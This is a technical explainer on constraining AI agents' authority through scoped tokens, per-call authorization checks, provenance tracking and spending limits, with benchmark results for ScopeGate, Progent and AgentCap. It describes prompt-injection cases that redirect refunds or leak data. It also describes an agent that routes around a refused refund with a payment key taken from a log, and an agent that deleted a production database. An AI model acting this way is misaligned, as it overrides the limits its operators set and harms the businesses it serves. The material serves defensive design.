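Short-lived tokens can take longer to cancel than ordinary API tokens. When a user withdraws an application's access, Railway cancels the application's refresh token immediately, but existing access tokens keep working until they expire, which takes up to an hour. An ordinary API token stops working as soon as the user deletes it. Many services accept this delay so they can check a token without looking it up in a central list each time.

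### Tokens for one recipient

A token can also specify its audience, the service that should accept it. This matters when an agent uses many tools, because a token stolen from the calendar tool shouldn't work on the payment tool.

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this a requirement for servers that use its authorization system. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes that revision as current in September. Suppose the refund agent reaches the payment service through an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

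1. The harness asks an authorization server for a token and names the MCP server as the intended recipient.
2. The authorization server issues a token for that recipient.
3. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it and rejects any other.
4. To call the payment service, the MCP server uses a separate token, which the payment service's own authorization server has issued.

The MCP server must not forward the token it received in step 3. Glama's *basic security best practices*, a copy of the protocol's earlier guidance, calls this mistake "token passthrough". The server accepts a token without checking whom it was for and passes it to the next service. If that service doesn't check either, a token for one tool gives access to all of them.

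These rules have large gaps in practice. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole system optional and specifies that servers on the user's machine should take credentials from their environment instead. The rules wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent called Railway's API directly with a token Railway had issued for that API.

Many public servers don't follow them either. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

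### Tokens for one sender

A service can tie a token to the sender's private key, as in Hartman's design, so a copied token is useless without the key. Two OAuth standards do this. With mutual TLS, the sender proves it has the key when it opens the connection, while with DPoP it signs a proof for each request that covers the request's HTTP method and web address.

The service has to support one of these standards, and the sender has to store its private key. If PocketOS had stored the key in a file next to the token, the agent could have used both. Sender binding works best when a broker or a hardware chip holds the key.

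### Acting for a particular user

If the agent uses a separate credential for each user instead of a shared one, the service can apply that user's own permissions. The service would then refuse the employee who asked for everyone's salaries, just as it would if they made the request without the agent.

This would not have protected PocketOS, where the user was allowed to delete the database. Each user also has to consent, and somebody has to store the resulting tokens, which is how Posta's company ended up with a database it worried about. The shop has a more basic problem because its customers have no accounts with the payment service, and so no permissions there for the agent to use.

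Where users do have accounts, token exchange can carry their identity from one program to the next. The standard is RFC 8693, published in 2020. Suppose Alice, an engineer, asks an agent to read the issues in one software project:

1. The agent sends the authorization server Alice's token, and a second token that proves its own identity.
2. It states which service it wants to call and what scope it needs.
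3. The authorization server decides whether this agent may act for Alice, and with how much of her authority.
4. It issues a new token that names Alice as the person whose authority the agent is using and the agent as the party acting for her.

If that agent passes work to another, the next token can record both agents. The project service can then distinguish Alice's own requests from those an agent makes for her, and an investigator can later see which agent was involved. But the standard lets the authorization server decide how broad the new scope is, so a poorly configured server could give every agent all of Alice's access and still follow the standard.

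RFC 9396, from 2023, addresses the scope itself. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "refunds". Under this standard, a program can request permission with a structured description, and the standard's own examples include a payment with a stated amount and recipient. The shop's version might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "1042",
  "maximum_amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "40.00"},
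  "destination": "original_card"
}
```

A token with these details couldn't be used to issue a $400 refund or change the payout account. Only the "type" field is required, and each service defines its own types and the meaning of the other fields. An authorization server must reject any type it doesn't recognize. The shop can therefore use this only if its payment service has defined a type for such refunds and checks the details whenever someone presents the token.

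### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the new credential should allow no more than the old one. Cryptography can enforce this rule. Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, use a function called HMAC, which combines a secret with some text to make a short code that nobody can produce without the secret. The service keeps a secret *K* and signs the token's identifier:

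*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

To add a restriction *r*₁, such as "order 1042 only", the holder uses the old signature as the secret for a new one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)

The holder gives the sub-agent the identifier, the restriction *r*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add a restriction *r*₂ by computing HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂). It can't remove *r*₁, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. The service has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check every restriction.

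This lets an agent narrow a token without contacting the service, but doesn't require it to. A careless or misled main agent can still give its sub-agent its full access. Software outside the model should therefore choose the restrictions for each kind of subtask.

Narrower tokens also don't prevent duplicate refunds. If two agents are both allowed to refund order 1042, each can do so unless some program records that the shop has already refunded it.

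### A test of delegated credentials

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how well current software enforces limits like these. In their paper, dated 31 August 2026, they assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes and consider what the agent can then do. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents.

The researchers first built a simple runtime in which every agent and sub-agent shares one powerful token and the model decides which actions are allowed. They tried four attacks on it: misusing a legitimate agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four worked, as they were bound to, because the runtime had no check outside the model. How useful the result is depends on how closely real frameworks resemble this runtime.

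The researchers compared three popular agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules with eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each handover, revocation and enforcement outside the model. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, read the relevant code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. In their default configurations, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, which makes that result more credible. MCP did better, mainly because its tokens are short-lived and tied to one server, but it has no rule that authority must shrink when one agent delegates to another.

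Dantuluri and Sundi then rated nine standards and token formats against the same eight requirements, and none met them all. Some of their ratings are below. SPIFFE/SPIRE is a system that gives each program an identity it can prove.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Can only narrow | Bound to the sender | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
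| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

The paper's ratings are judgements based on reading specifications, and they aren't always consistent. MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation in one table but none for either in another. For audit records, it gets no credit in the first table and partial credit in the second. The broader finding is more reliable, because these standards solve different problems and their designers expected people to combine them.

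The paper's own broker combines them in about 160 lines of Python. Whenever an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving program's identity. It then checks every tool call against the token. The broker blocked the four original attacks and 11 more aimed at its design. It also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but that result adds little evidence of security because random guesses at an HMAC signature should always fail.

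In another test, Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The gap is this large mostly because they gave the sub-agents small tasks in a large system. More importantly, the number of actions a sub-agent can take with the broker depends only on its task, so it doesn't grow when the company connects more tools.

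The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, so speed is no reason to avoid using one. Giving every program a reliable identity is harder. When an attacker presented both the stolen token and the victim's identity, the broker accepted them, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected.

The broker's code hasn't been released, and the broker hasn't been connected to the frameworks or tested with a live model. The claim that it blocks confused deputies also needs qualifying, because the broker checks a token's signature, holder and restrictions, none of which shows why an agent wants to act. It can stop an agent from going beyond its grant, but if the grant covers refunds, a misled agent can still issue a refund it shouldn't.

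### Where scope runs out

Suppose the payment service lets the shop give the agent a key that works only for refunds. An attacker who controls the agent can then no longer change the payout account, which could have cost the shop all its takings.

The key stops one of the five unwanted requests in the shop's original list. It still allows the $400 refund on someone else's order, the second refund for the kettle and the $40 sent to a stranger's account. Some services might also let the shop set a maximum amount or require refunds to go to the original card, and each limit would stop one more request.

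Very few services could offer a key that works only for the current customer's order. The shop sets the key's scope when it creates the key, before the customer writes in. The payment service has a record of which card paid, but not of who is talking to the agent. In a 2026 paper that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Sharma and Grossman describe agents' access to APIs as all-or-nothing. Railway's viewer and member levels are finer than that, but they still apply to a whole project or workspace.

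The shop could get closer by having its own program issue a new token for each refund, containing details like those in the example above. But before issuing one for order 1042, the program would have to look up who bought the kettle, what they paid and whether the shop has already refunded them.

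## Checking each action before it runs

A program that can look up who bought the kettle and what they paid can also decide whether the refund should go ahead. If Act(*s*) is again the set of calls that a service accepts with credential *s*, a tool call *c* should run only when

*c* ∈ Act(*s*) and Rule(*c*, context) = allow.

The payment service already tests the first condition. The shop has to supply the second, a rule outside the model that allows these arguments in this context. The context includes who has logged in, which orders are theirs and which refunds the shop has already paid. Deciding each call this way is called per-call authorization, and the place where a program can still stop the call is called the enforcement point.

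### Three different checks

Suppose a customer returns an $80 toaster, order 1050. Text on the courier's tracking page tells the agent to send the money to an attacker's account, and the model proposes an $80 refund to that account. The software around the model could ask three questions about the call:

- Does the tool exist? Yes, the shop gave the agent a refund tool.
- Are the arguments well formed? Yes, the amount is a number and the account number has the right length.
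- Has the shop authorised these values? No, because the toaster's buyer paid with a different card.

The first check, capability gating, limits the agent to the tools its developer chose in advance. The second compares the call with a schema, which describes the arguments a tool takes. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic argues that popular frameworks provide these two checks but leave the third, authorisation, to whoever builds the agent. If nobody adds it, the model's output in effect determines what the shop has authorised.

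### What the frameworks do by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents, at fixed versions so that others can check the same lines. He looked for code that compares a tool call's actual argument values with a rule before the tool runs, and refuses the call unless the rule allows it. None of the three had this by default.

- **LangChain and LangGraph**, two related frameworks, find the tool by name, usually check the shape of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's answer doesn't work as a veto.
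- **LlamaIndex**, at version 0.14.23, checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the framework tells the model so and raises no security alert.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets a developer choose which actions to offer and limit the key's scope. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and the payment reference as the model wrote them.

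Mellafe Zuvic treats these as design choices and doesn't claim to have found a software vulnerability. Developers can add the missing check to any of the three. He didn't test any live services, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that the public code doesn't show.

LangChain still runs tool calls without approval by default. *Human-in-the-loop*, a page in its current documentation, describes a component that pauses a tool call until a person approves it. From version 1.3.3, the component can test the call's arguments to determine whether to pause. But a developer has to install the component and list the tools it covers. Any tool missing from the list runs without a pause, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

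A test of arguments can easily go wrong. One example rule in the documentation pauses any attempt to write a file whose path doesn't start with "/workspace/". The path "/workspace/../secrets" passes that test, although on most systems it leads outside the folder. A careful rule converts each value to its final form before comparing it, as Surapani and colleagues recommend.

Stripe has gone further in its hosted server for agents, which Mellafe Zuvic did not audit. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marks creating a refund as needing human confirmation. From December 2026, the server will also reject full-access secret keys. However, the server offers one general tool for writing data, which covers creating a refund, updating an invoice and deleting a coupon, so giving an agent that tool does little to limit what the agent may do with it.

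### How often models propose a forbidden call

The missing check wouldn't matter much if models rarely proposed forbidden calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested how often 27 models did so by giving them hostile text that presented a dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task. He counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the action, though the test harness prevented any real effect.

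Twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, attempted it in every trial, while the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did.

The wording of the attack made a large difference in separate, paired tests. The model mistral-large attempted the action in 2.7% of cases when the text simply demanded it, and in 45.9% when the text made it look like part of the job. But the rate for Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish, possibly because it had trouble writing tool calls in the format the test required.

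These rates depend on one person's collection of single-turn attacks and on his own division of models into cheap and flagship. He gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups, and both contain models with high rates. Still, the result should worry a shop that handles thousands of routine conversations, because it has a good reason to choose a cheap model. Even with a flagship model, it would be exposed to almost one in five of these attacks.

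### ScopeGate's five steps

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own version of the missing check. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decision. For each proposed call, it works through these steps:

1. **Scope.** Refuse if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Authorisation.** For every argument that the policy restricts, refuse unless the value is on the permitted list.
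3. **Money.** For a payment tool, refuse unless the amount *a* is a finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** If the tool requires an idempotency key, refuse unless trusted software has supplied one. This key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeat of the same request.
5. **Default.** Allow the call if it has passed every step. If any step produces an error, refuse.

In the toaster example, the shop's policy would list the refund tool but not the tool for changing the payout account, and would cap refunds at $100. When the customer logs in, ordinary code would look up their orders and add order 1050 and its original card to the permitted lists.

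| Proposed call | ScopeGate | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on order 1050 to the original card | Allows | The call passes every step |
| Refund $80 on order 1050 to another account | Refuses | Authorisation |
| Refund "NaN" on order 1050 to the original card | Refuses | Money |
| Refund $400 on order 1043 | Refuses | Authorisation, because the order isn't this customer's |
| Change the payout account | Refuses | Scope |
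| Refund $80 on order 1050 again, with a new idempotency key | Allows | No step counts earlier refunds |

NaN ("not a number") is a value that programs use for the result of an undefined calculation. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than 100 lets NaN through. An early version of ScopeGate had this flaw, which Mellafe Zuvic's tests caught. The current version requires the amount to be within the allowed range, so it refuses NaN.

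The request in the last row breaks the shop's rule of one refund per order. ScopeGate checks that an idempotency key is present but not whether the shop has already refunded the order. If the shop used the order number as the key, the payment service would treat a second request as a repeat for as long as it kept a record of the first. Otherwise, the checking program needs its own record of refunds.

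*Agenra* (2026) describes a language for rules that depend on earlier calls. It counts an authorised call even if the call fails after the check or its result never arrives. That suits refunds, because a request that timed out may still have paid the customer. Agenra's formal guarantees assume one call at a time, so if two sub-agents request the same refund together, the shop's checker has to record the first request before it considers the second.

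ScopeGate also tests each argument separately. If a customer paid for two orders with different cards, both cards are on the permitted list, so the agent could refund one order to the other order's card. To enforce the shop's rule exactly, the check would have to look up the card used for the order in the request.

### How well ScopeGate did

Mellafe Zuvic took the hostile payout change that LangChain had carried out in his demonstration and sent the identical call through ScopeGate. ScopeGate refused it because the attacker's account wasn't on the permitted list. He then ran several other tests:

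- **Fixed attacks.** ScopeGate allowed none of 48 forbidden calls. They included invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys.
- **An attacker that adapts.** The model GLM-5.2 had 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 forbidden calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Another nine attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.
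- **Legitimate calls.** ScopeGate refused none of 10.
- **Payment agents.** In a simulated payment service, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air each tried to pay an attacker in 10 out of 10 trials. ScopeGate refused every payment.

Mellafe Zuvic works alone and wrote the control, the attacks and the tests, so these zeros cover only the attacks he thought of and one model's 40 attempts. The design also guaranteed some of the results, because a program that permits only listed accounts will refuse any other account, whatever text misled the model. The tests are most useful for finding mistakes in the code, such as the NaN bug. He has published the code, so others can add their own attacks.

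Ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would interfere with legitimate customer requests. A shop could find out before turning ScopeGate on by running past refunds through the policy.

### Why the model must not supply the rule

Suppose the shop's refund tool has an extra argument, "account verified", which the model fills in. The text that led the model to change the account can also lead it to write "yes". Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular. He also rules out indirect routes, such as a permitted list that a model drafted months earlier, or one that a program fills from a model's summary of the conversation.

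*The Claws in Plain Sight* follows the same principle by fixing each tool's destination when a developer registers the tool. A destination or policy label that the model writes later can't change the decision. In Agenra, the agent may request actions but may not edit the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals.

This leaves people to write the rules, which is manageable for a refund agent but much harder for an assistant that handles email, travel and banking. People will also forget some rules, and *Agenra* acknowledges that a checker can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy. Several designs therefore let a model help with the rules, while limiting the damage it can do.

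In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The policy lists the permitted tools and sets conditions on their arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

The policy often has to change as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice asks in the email for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those messages and post the result. Another message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model that updates the policy might follow that instruction and propose letting the agent send email.

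Progent tests each proposed change with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions covers another. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*).

The policy can be narrowed automatically, but widening it requires approval. Permission to send email would widen the policy, so that request goes to an approver.

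Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel and Slack and hides hostile instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent and every wider policy approved automatically, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged and zero with human review. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

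*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver will detect the loosening, but if the approver always says yes, the attacker still gets whatever change the model proposed.

Progent's assumption that the user is honest is a bigger problem for the shop. The shop's user is a customer, and a policy drafted from "refund $400 on order 1043" might allow that refund. The shop would have to put its refund rule in one of Progent's fixed policies, which apply first and which the drafted policy can't override.

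Two later designs give the model less to decide. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model drafts a plan from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing outside text. A control program then replaces the plan's security settings with trusted ones and checks each argument again when the agent makes the call. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to label facts, such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules decide whether to allow the action. A mislabelled fact can still lead to a wrong decision, but the model can't approve an action directly.

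### Checking where an argument came from

A list of permitted values works when the owner knows them in advance. But an agent that pays a person's bills may have to pay a company it has never dealt with. The enforcement point can instead check where the recipient's account number came from (its "argument provenance"). If the number came from the user's request, the payment may be fine. If it appears only in a stranger's email, the agent probably shouldn't use it.

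CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds the whole agent around this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. It doesn't read the outside text.
2. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an amount. It can't give instructions to the planning model.
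3. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches labels to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the shop's agent worked this way, the program for a delivery question would look up the parcel and report its status. An instruction on the courier's page couldn't add a step that changes the payout account. The labels and the policy would still be needed to protect the arguments, because a program that correctly includes a refund could otherwise pick up the wrong account from the page.

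*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that controls which network services an agent may use. If the sandbox permits email, a misled agent can send private data in an ordinary-looking email, whereas CaMeL can refuse to send it because of where the data came from. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and that the agent completes less useful work. Their system only adds a check between an existing agent and its tools, but it doesn't track where values come from.

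### AgentCap's one-use permissions

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, build on both lines of work. Their system, AgentCap, leaves the agent's design alone, as Progent does, and checks the source of important arguments, as CaMeL does. It also issues a separate permission for each action:

1. The model proposes a tool call and states its purpose, chosen from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine checks the call. Among other things, the tool must be in the catalogue, the purpose must be one the policy permits for that tool, and protected arguments must come from acceptable sources. The agent must also have completed any earlier steps the policy requires.
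3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token also says when it expires and how many times it works.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and works only once. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The model supplies the stated purpose, so it can be false if the model has been misled. AgentCap uses the stated purpose only to limit the token to purposes that the policy already permits.

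To let AgentCap check where a payment's recipient came from, the policy's author marks the recipient as a protected argument and decides which sources to trust, such as the user's request and certain fields in the company's own records. AgentCap refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. The payment can go ahead if the recipient also appears in a trusted source.

This would stop the toaster refund, because the attacker's account appears only on the courier's page. It wouldn't stop a customer who types a stranger's account number into the conversation if the shop trusts the customer's request as a source. The shop should take a refund's destination only from the order record.

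The token's listed fields also don't include the argument values. The engine checks the recipient, but the token might permit one write to the bank's transfers without specifying the recipient. AgentCap therefore relies on its own software to send the same call that the engine checked, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat that software as trusted. For calls that need confirmation, *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties the approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete call. If anything changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches.

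AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or anomalous action. After two such actions in a row, the score is 0.392 and the agent can no longer make changes. After three, AgentCap cuts it off. This limits an attacker's chances to probe the policy, but a hostile customer might use it to shut down an agent that serves all customers.

### What AgentCap stopped and what it cost

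Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, and InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacks meant to cause direct harm or steal data. They ran each test with and without AgentCap, using the same model, tasks and attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
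|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The agent completes less useful work because AgentCap refuses some legitimate calls, for example when an earlier step is missing or no trusted source contains the argument. In a shop, a member of staff would then have to handle some honest customers' refunds. That is a reasonable tradeoff for protecting payments, but probably not for every harmless lookup.

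Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures came from attacks meant to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the attacker controlled an argument that the policy didn't protect, or supplied a value through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Both of these are mistakes in the policy. AgentCap has a program that looks for conflicts between rules before deployment, and it found that no agent could ever obtain the permission to delete customers. The program doesn't yet look for unprotected arguments.

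Each result comes from a single run, so how much the numbers would vary between runs is unknown. The fall from 45.63% to 5.09% over 949 attacks is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's slight gain in completed tasks could easily be. The 7.2-point loss on AgentDojo is seven tasks out of 97.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent's published code on the same AgentDojo attacks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. AgentCap also let fewer attacks through. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, Progent's generated policies often limited arguments to values the model had expected, and so blocked other legitimate values.

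That explanation is plausible, but the comparison gave AgentCap an advantage. Its developers wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then left it unchanged during the tests, while Progent's model had to write policies as it went. The result suggests that a carefully handwritten policy works better than a model-generated one when the owner knows the tasks in advance, as the shop does. It is weaker evidence about general assistants, because nobody can write all their rules beforehand.

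Speed isn't an obstacle. At the median, issuing a token took 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9.

### In the application, in a gateway or at the service

The shop can run its check inside the application that contains the agent, in a gateway between the application and the payment service, or at the payment service itself. Mellafe Zuvic says ScopeGate would give the same protection in the application, in a program beside it or in a central gateway, provided every call that changes something passes through ScopeGate. He tested it only in the application.

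| Where the check runs | What it can know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the application | The customer's login, the conversation and the sources the agent has read | Calls that don't go through the application |
| In a gateway | The operation, its arguments, and whatever the application passes on about the customer | Why the agent made the call, and calls that don't go through the gateway |
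| At the payment service | Every call made with the key, and the service's own payment records | Who the customer is and what the shop's rule says |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the check. Moving it away from the model and closer to the service makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task.

They illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary to an outside address. A check in the application can record that the instruction came from the invitation and refuse the email for that reason. A check in the email tool has access to the outside address but not the invitation. It could block every outside address, but that would stop legitimate messages too. A gateway has the same problem unless the application passes on the instruction's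 source.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs checks in several places. For the shop, the application would match the order with the customer. The gateway would hold the payment key and apply the $100 ceiling again, and the payment service would enforce whatever limits it offers. These checks repeat similar rules, which can become inconsistent when somebody changes one and forgets the others.

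### A second path to the payment service

Suppose the application and the gateway both refuse refunds to any account except the original card. The shop has also given the agent a tool for running commands on the server, so that the agent can read log files. An old log contains the payment key.

After the refusal, the model proposes a command that sends the refund straight to the payment service with the key from the log. The application's refund rule doesn't apply because this is a command, not a refund call, and the request never reaches the gateway. The key is valid, so the payment service pays the attacker's account.

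PocketOS lost its database through a direct call to Railway's API, so a rule attached to a tool for deleting volumes would not have applied. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap in Progent when it runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools, because it can't check tools built into the agent. A developer can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

A limit at the payment service applies to both paths. If the service blocked refunds to any account except the original card, the direct request would fail too. But no such limit covers the shop's whole rule, so the shop also has to block the direct path.

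To make the agent's payment requests go through the gateway, the shop can replace the payment key and give the new one only to the gateway, which acts as a broker. The shop can also remove the command tool, or at least stop the agent's server from connecting to the payment service except through the gateway. It should also look for other routes to the payment service, such as a bookkeeping script with its own key, or a browser on the same server that is still logged in to the service's website.

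## Spending limits, human approval and undo for actions that rules let through

The agent can lose the shop a lot of money with refunds that follow the rule exactly, even if the shop has closed every other route to the payment service so that each refund has to pass its check.

### Five hundred refunds of $100

Word spreads that the shop's agent accepts any complaint. In one day, 500 customers who each bought something for $100 report that it arrived broken. Each asks for a refund on their own order, to the original card, for an amount within the limit. The check allows all 500 refunds, and the shop pays out $50,000.

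A daily ceiling of $2,000 would stop the refunds after the first 20, and the shop wouldn't need to work out which complaints were false. If *S* is the total refunded in the past 24 hours and *L* is the ceiling, the checking program allows a refund of *a* dollars only when

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and then adds *a* to *S*. A rolling 24 hours is safer than a total that resets at midnight, because an attacker could take $2,000 just before the reset and another $2,000 just after it.

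As with duplicate refunds, the program has to record each request before it considers the next. Otherwise, if *S* is $1,960 and two customers request $40 refunds at the same moment, both pass and the shop pays $2,040. An attacker who sent hundreds of requests at once could get far past the ceiling.

Ceilings also affect honest customers. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that usage limits can stop an agent partway through its work and waste what it has already spent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, says an agent must stop, escalate or roll back when its budget runs out. The shop's agent should escalate, so that a member of staff handles the 21st customer's complaint. The shop should also find out why the agent reached the ceiling, because an attacker who takes $2,000 a day will have $60,000 after 30 days.

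### Sharing a limit between agents and services

A ceiling is harder to enforce when several agents spend from it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes limits that pass from an agent to its sub-agents. Software outside the model sets them when a session starts. They cover the length of the chain of agents, the number of irreversible actions and the total damage the agents could do, among other things. Each resource *r* has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach only

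permitted resources ∩ {*r* : damage(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already used}.

A sub-agent's count starts at the amount its parent has already used. Its limit and its list of permitted resources can only stay the same or shrink, so it can never reach more than its parent could.

These limits wouldn't stop the 500 refunds because each conversation is a separate session with its own budget. Muruaga assumes the attacker can't operate across sessions. The shop needs a running total across conversations.

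Another approach is to split a budget between agents. In the software that *Concordat* (2026) describes, an agent that hands over work also gives the sub-agent part of its budget. The software subtracts that amount from the agent's own budget, so the two can't spend the same dollar twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The developers have fixed this, but the application still has to report how many dollars each action costs, because the software doesn't have the prices.

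The shop would have the same problem if its agent could also issue store credit and order replacement kettles. The payment service counts refunds, the shop's own software counts credit, and the warehouse counts kettles, so a dishonest customer could collect all three without exceeding any one limit. To prevent this, the shop has to convert all three to dollars and make every service use the same counter.

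Spending can be limited by adding up dollars, but it is harder to limit what an agent can learn or reveal by combining information from several permitted sources. For example, a customer's address and a note that nobody will be home until Friday may each be harmless alone, but a burglar who has both knows which house is empty. A September 2026 review by Surapani and colleagues rates ten families of security mechanisms on whether they can limit this kind of accumulation. Eight don't limit it at all and two help partially, making this the least satisfied of the review's seven requirements. The finding is about information, so it doesn't mean that limiting spending is an unsolved problem.

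Muruaga partly addresses information leaks by forbidding certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. To test this, he inserted attack calls directly into the agent's work, so the result didn't depend on whether an attack could get a model to make those calls. The success rate of data theft on AgentDojo fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The share of users' tasks that the agent completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Somebody has to list every dangerous combination in advance, and the method doesn't measure how much the agent has revealed through the combinations that are still allowed.

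### Tools that accept almost anything

The shop's check can compare a refund with $100 because the refund tool has a field for the amount. A shell, which runs any command on a computer, has one field containing the whole command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but allowing it also allows whatever code is in the script.

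A tool that accepts any SQL command has the same problem. If the shop blocks commands containing the word DELETE, the agent can still use UPDATE to blank every customer's address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which the caller writes the operations it wants as text. A tool that forwards any such text lets the agent check whether a website is running or delete its database.

People often allow such tools without noticing how much that permits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of its command-line coding tool had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval; 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs any program the agent writes, so in practice allowing one permits almost as much as allowing any command.

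The remedy is to replace the general tool with narrow operations. The shop could give its agent one operation that looks up an order and another that lists the order's past refunds, instead of letting it run any SQL query. The code behind each operation would take the customer's identity from the login, so the model couldn't retrieve another customer's orders.

This makes the agent less useful. If a customer asks which of last year's purchases are still under warranty and nobody has built that lookup, the agent has to pass the question to staff. The loss is small for a refund agent, because most customers ask for the same few things.

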